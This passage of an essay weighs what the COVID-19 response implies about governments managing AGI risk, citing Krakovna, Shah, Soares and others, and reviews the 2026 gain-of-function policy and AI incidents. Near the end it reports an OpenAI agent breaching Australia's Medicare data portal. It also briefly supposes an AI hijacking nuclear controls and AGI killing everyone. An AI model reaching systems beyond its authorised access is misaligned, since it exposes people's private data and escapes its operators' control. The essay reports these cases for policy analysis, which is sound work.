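Other critics expect governments to do too much about AI. Roger Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, argues directly from COVID-19. He says officials trusted worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and let emergency measures become lasting policy, and that fear of AI could likewise lead to permanent state control over computing and research. Hanson does not rely on the pandemic. He advised the White House to do nothing special about AI, arguing that governments do badly in fields such as nuclear energy, zoning and medicine, where the public has little experience or cannot easily see the results. Sayash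 Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), also draw on other history, including the US government's failed attempt to restrict encryption software. The pandemic is weak evidence for Bate's claim that governments rarely give up emergency powers, since most democracies had lifted nearly all their restrictions by 2023. His criticism that officials weighed costs carelessly is better supported, and Hallett made it too.

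### Whether the pandemic resembled a slow takeoff

Ngo hoped that governments would have more time with AI than they had with the virus. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a world that went through a century's worth of change in a decade before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky did not expect anything like that. He said that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized, though two months later he said only that this would not surprise him. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so his original remark was wrong. But extra time helps only if governments use it, and many did not use the time they had in the pandemic.

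Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had made this point in May 2020 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She used AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, people could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. Krakovna argued that institutions had the same advantages during the pandemic but that most wasted them.

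Governments had experience with SARS, but they failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Experts had warned about coronaviruses for years, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but most did not stockpile protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March, people were still calling the danger overblown, and anyone who wanted to act early risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where sceptics might dismiss each advance as not real AI until it was too late. She doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first.

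She later reviewed her argument and found more evidence for it. The British government had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas". Britain and Canada had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she also thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when the new warning resembles an old one.

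Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on AI safety, agreed that institutions had quite likely failed on a large scale, but he doubted that the failure would carry over to AI. Most institutions had taken about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. Shah also expected that institutions would sometimes adopt terrible policies, then notice and fix them, as the FDA did with its testing rules in less than four weeks. Such delays did great damage while COVID-19 infections doubled every few days, but they would matter little if governments had several years to act on AI. The weakness in Shah's argument is that a shortage of tests is obvious, whereas a bad AI policy might cause no visible harm until it was too late to correct. Shah did concede that AI may never produce the moment of crisis that makes governments hurry.

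Shah's other main argument was that AI developers could prevent problems, whereas governments can only limit the damage once a new virus is spreading. Developers could study failures in weak systems and remove the causes before they built powerful ones. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah answered that the fair comparison was with what governments had done about pandemics before COVID-19, and he did not know how well they had done. Krakovna's evidence suggests that they had done badly, since years of warnings had not persuaded most governments to stockpile even basic supplies.

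Shah argued that the pandemic was hard because it created new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour would stay much the same as systems became more powerful. Another participant objected that governments had failed at simple tasks that everyone understood. Shah agreed, withdrew the argument, and amended his comment to say that novelty did not explain the failure.

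Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thought that Krakovna had compared the pandemic to the wrong kind of takeoff. In his view, the virus appeared suddenly after a long period of affecting nobody, as a powerful AI system would in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. A reader replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given the world plenty of warning. Krakovna answered that governments' actions in 2020, once the threat was clear, are most informative about a takeoff lasting months, while their level of preparation before 2020 is most informative about a slow one.

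Krakovna's distinction between preparing and reacting makes the pandemic more discouraging for optimists than Barnett allowed, because governments were worse at preparing. But Barnett was right that AI would be hard to overlook, and Krakovna accepted that a gradual increase in its abilities was a reason for optimism. She doubted only that seeing AI everywhere would make people fear the next system. If every home had a robot, she wrote, some people would take the risks more seriously, but others would say that their robot was not trying to take over the world.

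### Ways in which COVID-19 was the easier problem

Even if the pandemic was a fair test of governments, AGI could be a harder one. Dai listed several reasons to think so when he answered Kulveit's argument from the countries that had responded well:

- People find it fairly easy to understand how a virus harms them and what would stop it.
- Humanity had long experience of pandemics.
- Some effective measures were cheap compared with anything available against AI, such as giving everyone good masks and closing borders.
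- A virus does not plan and cannot fight back intelligently.
- AI raises every kind of political quarrel that COVID-19 did and adds more, such as who should control the systems, what values they should have and whether they have rights.

Kulveit disputed the first item. He said people understood roughly how the virus spread from person to person but were often badly confused about exponential growth. He had helped make an educational game about it, and some policymakers said the game finally helped them understand, a year into the pandemic. He also suggested why governments might take AI more seriously. COVID-19 killed people and ruined businesses, but it did not threaten states, and some became more powerful during it. AI might clearly threaten states' survival. However, that threat could also push a state to race to build AGI before a rival does.

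Dai's list leaves out one way in which AI could be easier to manage than a pandemic. Pandemic measures depended on almost everyone cooperating, whereas only a few companies can build the most advanced AI systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think this advantage is short-lived. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government would therefore need increasingly intrusive rules to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

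The two problems also differ in how much harm the worst governments can do to everyone else. In 2020, Taiwan could protect most of its people even while the United States was failing. If one uncontrolled AGI could threaten the whole world, careful countries would gain little from caution unless they could also restrain the careless ones. The variation between countries that encouraged Kulveit is therefore less reassuring for AI than for COVID-19.

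Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, thinks handling AGI would be much harder than anything governments have done, including their better work on nuclear weapons and the Y2K computer bug. The discussion of his essay *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* shows that he treats COVID-19 as a test of whether people worried about such risks can make a government perform far better than usual, not as proof that governments always fail. He thinks it may be the last comparable test before AGI. On this view, even a decent response to COVID-19 would not be very reassuring, because AGI would require a better response than any government has yet given.

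### How far one case should change a forecast

Christiano wrote in 2022 that he had once put the chance of a sensible response to AI at about even, and that COVID-19 had lowered his estimate. Krakovna said the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk slightly. Dai said he had already been pessimistic, and that the pandemic mainly showed him in more detail how institutions were likely to fail.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, recommends small changes like these in *Against learning from dramatic events* (2024). His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone is undecided about whether laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or in 10%, and so expects one in about 21% of decades. Proof that COVID-19 was a leak should raise that estimate to only 27.5%, and proof that it was not should lower it to about 20%. Alexander makes exceptions for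 events that reveal a deep flaw in a person's picture of the world, or that the person had thought almost impossible. Few people who knew much about governments in 2019 would have thought a bungled pandemic response almost impossible.

An invented example shows how the same reasoning applies to AGI. Suppose that before the pandemic someone gives governments a 50% chance of failing to manage AGI. They think that if governments are going to fail at AGI, the probability of a bad pandemic response is 0.9. If governments are going to succeed at AGI, the probability of a bad pandemic response is still 0.6, because the problems are so different. After seeing a bad response, their probability that governments will fail at AGI should be

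(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

If they replace 0.6 with 0.3, their estimate rises to 75%. With 0.9, it stays at the 50% they started with, because the pandemic is then not evidence either way.

The dispute over the second premise is mostly about whether 0.6 or 0.3 is closer to the truth. Someone who thinks that both problems test the same general competence, and that AGI is the harder test, should choose a low number, because a government able to pass the hard test would probably have passed the easy one. This is how Dai's list supports pessimism. Shah and Barnett give reasons for a higher number, because a government that is bad at acting within weeks might still manage a problem it has years to address. The starting estimate also matters, since with the 0.6 figure, someone who already gave governments a 90% chance of failure would move only to 93%.

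The calculation also treats the whole pandemic as one bad result, but anyone who counts the test kits as evidence about AGI has to count the vaccines too. Suppose the person who has reached 60% thinks that a success like Operation Warp Speed had a probability of 0.3 if governments will fail at AGI and 0.45 if they will succeed. Counting that success brings them back to 50%, though these numbers are as invented as the others.

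## Whether governments act after a warning

Operation Warp Speed responded to a disaster that was already killing people. To manage AGI risk, governments would instead have to treat a survivable disaster as a reason to prevent a worse one. Nate Soares thinks the years after COVID-19 showed that they will not do this.

### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

In early 2021 Soares advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. In October 2022 he judged in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that the practice had gone badly.

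Soares's test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19, which he thought should be far easier than restraining AI. Governments fund much of the research, so they could stop a lot of it by ending that funding. Hardly anyone profits from it, and Soares put its supporters at about half a dozen researchers who find the work cool and think it might help. The pandemic had also just killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. AI companies, by contrast, expect enormous profits, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. Yet no ban followed, and the US government kept funding experiments that Soares thought made another pandemic more likely. If governments would not ban this research even after a pandemic, he saw little reason to expect them to take the harder step of restraining AI after an AI warning shot.

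Soares acknowledged that someone could reject his conclusion by believing that AI will go well without much help from governments. They could also believe that governments listen to senior advisers, and that the people who gave good advice about pandemics in 2021 were too young and obscure to be heard. He had some sympathy for this second view and wished for a way to test it. But he argued that anyone who relies on governments to act after a warning shot now has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

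Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, clarified in the discussion that Soares was arguing against plans that need some government to perform better than any has before, not against all efforts to improve policy.

In a 2022 online discussion of AI regulation, one participant challenged campaigners to get gain-of-function research banned before moving on to AGI. They would learn a great deal if they succeeded, the participant argued, and if they failed, the optimists would lose their optimism sooner. Another participant replied that the ban would be harder in one respect, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had run the field for decades and did not like listening to outsiders. On AI, the second participant said, officials had no settled position and kept asking experts what to do.

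### Harder tasks that governments managed

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, knew of only one good counterargument to Soares, which was that governments are so large and varied that they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. A single failure would then be weak evidence that they will fail at another. He suggested this might leave a 10% chance of a sane response to AGI risk, and said the counterargument would be much more convincing if people could find examples.

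Readers offered several examples of governments acting on a warning. The Y2K bug, which left many older programs unable to handle dates after 1999, is a weak example because the deadline was fixed, the repair was known, and the owners of the programs would lose money if their systems failed. Asteroid tracking is closer to what AGI would require, since governments paid for protection against a disaster that nobody alive had seen. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and it has done so. But NASA did not have to stop anyone from doing something profitable, as governments might have to with AGI.

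Nuclear non-proliferation is the best example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. Many governments had far stronger reasons to want a bomb than anyone had to want gain-of-function research. One reader objected that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons and could pressure allies that depended on them for protection. This explains how governments succeeded, but they still achieved something harder than the gain-of-function ban Soares wanted, which is all Kokotajlo's point requires.

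The example is less reassuring about AI, because the great powers restrained other countries while keeping their own weapons, whereas AGI risk would require them to restrain themselves. Yudkowsky has also pointed out that a bigger bomb did not make its owner richer, while more powerful AI does, possibly until it crosses an unknown threshold and kills everyone. Another participant recalled that the futurist Anders Sandberg had summarized his research on bans by saying that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons, human cloning and the gases that damaged the ozone layer all fit that rule. Gain-of-function research should also have been easy to ban under it, so Sandberg's summary supports Soares's argument.

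### Whether anyone had really tried

Soares wrote that campaigners had achieved almost nothing "despite valiant effort". A policy worker in Britain came away from the pandemic with the opposite impression, that influencing policy was easy, worthwhile and neglected. They also noticed that nobody in the discussion had named a campaign for the ban or even a policy paper.

That is a fair complaint. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a forum post on the same idea, includes its author's vague recollection that leading biosecurity experts had not prioritized a ban because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk. A contributor to *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* warned newcomers against thinking that biosecurity is simple and that they would just ban all the research. If few people tried for a ban, its absence in 2022 is weak evidence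 of whether governments can be persuaded.

The failure of a campaign that people did run, for pandemic funding in the United States, is better evidence for Soares's view. The Biden administration's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped the money as the plan shrank into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Congress did approve smaller sums. According to someone who followed the effort, its supporters had enough connections to get the money onto the agenda but not enough power to protect it from competing interests. This defeat and the British policy worker's success each rest on one person's account, and they concern different governments, so neither is strong evidence.

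### A disaster with someone to blame

Another objection is that COVID-19 was the wrong sort of warning. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* compares an AI disaster with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident, but activists then won rules so strict that new American reactors stopped making financial sense. People regard a pandemic as a natural event and have no company to punish for it. If the press could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to condemn it. The post predicts something like the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a war in the wrong country but also huge new security agencies and budgets.

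Orders for new American reactors had collapsed several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the accident sped up a decline that had already begun. One reader added that the rules restricted civilian nuclear power and left military uses mostly alone. A similar crackdown on AI might stop the public from buying powerful chips while secret projects continued. Others doubted that an AI disaster would have a clear culprit. If a nuclear warhead went off in a city, some experts might blame an AI that had broken into the control system, while others blamed terrorists or an accident, and the public could lose interest before they settled the dispute.

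A crackdown might also fail to make AI safer. One reader argued that Congress would write rules that made sense to Congress and might accidentally outlaw some of the best ways to make AI safe. The argument that governments would crack down therefore gives good grounds to expect a strong reaction to a large disaster with an obvious culprit, but much weaker grounds to expect a sensible reaction, or any reaction to a small disaster or one with no clear culprit.

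Some of Soares's critics put their hope in companies instead. Shah and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, said they had always expected a warning shot to matter mainly by changing what AI developers do. Thomas Larsen, another researcher, gave an 80% chance that a warning shot would make developers more cautious and move resources into safety, and a 70% chance that this would then be enough, for a combined 56%. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that it would avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, for a combined chance of less than 1%. The two results are not fully comparable, since Lifland considered only futures already headed for disaster. But Larsen and Lifland differ mostly over the last step, how hard it is to make AGI safe, rather than over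 how people would react to a warning.

### What happened to the ban

The US government had tried to restrain gain-of-function research before COVID-19. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. In 2017 the first Trump administration let the funding resume, provided that a health department panel vetted the riskiest proposals. Britschgi (2025) recounts in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. He also writes that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, though NIH officials have denied that the work met their definition of gain-of-function research. The Biden administration tried to clarify the rules in 2024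 but left NIH and other funders to decide which of their own projects needed the tougher review.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order that required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, in other "countries of concern" and wherever oversight was inadequate. Agencies also had to suspend such research in the United States until the White House science office wrote a permanent policy, which was due within 120 days. The office had 180 days to produce a strategy for such research done without federal money.

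NIH stopped considering new grants for gain-of-function research within two days of the order, and in July 2025 it suspended 40 existing projects. Britschgi found that even critics of the research thought NIH had picked the wrong projects. The list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, but almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed the research, said that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting the dangerous projects they managed. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that a government will do exactly the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. The government then missed the 2 September deadline for a policy.

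The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July 2026, more than ten months after the science office's deadline. It prohibits federal funding for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it escape a vaccine and changing which species it infects. An independent body must review proposals that might come close to these outcomes, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya called this the first explicit prohibition on such research.

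The policy does not stop research that companies or foundations pay for. The government acknowledges in a footnote that ending all of it would take a new law. The policy also had not fully taken effect by mid-November. Agencies had until 17 November to tell institutions how to comply, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, included no such guidance from NIH. Projects that NIH had already flagged were still on hold.

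Many scientists dislike the policy, and their objections suggest that a ban is not the easy case Soares assumes. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules think the wording is too vague. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit that wants better oversight of risky research, had made a similar complaint about the 2025 order in *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise*, where it worried that a poorly defined pause would weaken the country's defences against biological threats. Soares considered the profits on each side but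 overlooked how hard it is to separate dangerous experiments from useful ones, even when nobody stands to make a fortune.

Governments have done less together. In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. The agreement covers prevention, supply chains and fairer access to vaccines, but it does not ban gain-of-function research. Countries put off the most contested part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that come from them. The agreement cannot take effect until countries have settled the annex and 60 of them have ratified it.

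Soares's "approximately nothing" is therefore out of date for the United States, though it is still accurate for the worldwide ban he had in mind. The American policy also provides something like the test he wanted of whether senior advisers matter. In 2025 two critics of gain-of-function research, Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., took over NIH and the health department, and a prohibition followed. Seniority evidently matters a lot, but even with the president and both men in favour, the government suspended the wrong projects and took 14 months to write a 12-page policy.

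Blame also mattered, since Bhattacharya and Kennedy both maintain that research of this kind created the COVID-19 virus in Wuhan. This supports the view that governments act when they have something to blame, even if its role is disputed. It also suggests that the ban depended on who won the 2024 election, and that Soares's example might still hold if the result had been different.

The most discouraging part for AI is that the policy came more than six years after the start of the pandemic. The 2025 order set a 90-day deadline for a new framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which could help someone build a pathogen. NIH issued its instructions in November 2026, and the scientists it funds have until July 2027 to switch to suppliers that comply. By then AI had become a new reason to act. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential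 AI threats* describes the administration as reviving biosecurity work, years after cuts to the departments responsible, out of fear that AI could help people carry out biological attacks.

### The AI warnings of 2026

Governments have now had warnings from AI itself, and the American government reacted to the first within weeks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), Trump administration officials first hinted at a clampdown. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, as the FDA requires of drug companies. Allies of Silicon Valley objected, and in early June the White House settled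 for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government before release.

Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It was responding to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in models anyone could already download. Officials had lifted both restrictions by the end of June.

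The government did act, but it overreacted and then dropped the restrictions. It went from a voluntary scheme to a total ban and back within a month, without a published standard for what would make a model safe enough. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that good relations with the White House mattered at least as much as safety. The ban fits Soares's prediction less well than Ngo's rule that governments over-restrict new technology, although Ngo's examples, such as nuclear power, stayed restricted for decades.

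Mythos was also a fairly easy case. Software makers such as Mozilla used private access to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, and they may have needed only a few weeks' head start. If a model made it much easier to design a biological weapon, the defences would include vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, which take far longer to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to build up its testing staff and defences now, because otherwise officials will have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing when the next such model arrives. They thought Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026.

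In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Ministers learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter rules. Planning rules within about two months of learning of a minor breach is neither negligent nor hysterical, but the government would have to write those rules before its response could be called competent. The longer delay was the three months before the government knew of the breach. Leicht and Phillips-Robins had warned in July that if companies do not have to report what they find, a government can act only on what it happens to hear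 about. The June ban may make this worse, since an executive who expects a ban has a reason to keep quiet.

International action has been the weakest. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Call is better than inaction because sharing alerts would address the failure that left Australia uninformed, but a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Neither the United States nor China signed, and their companies build nearly all of the most capable models.
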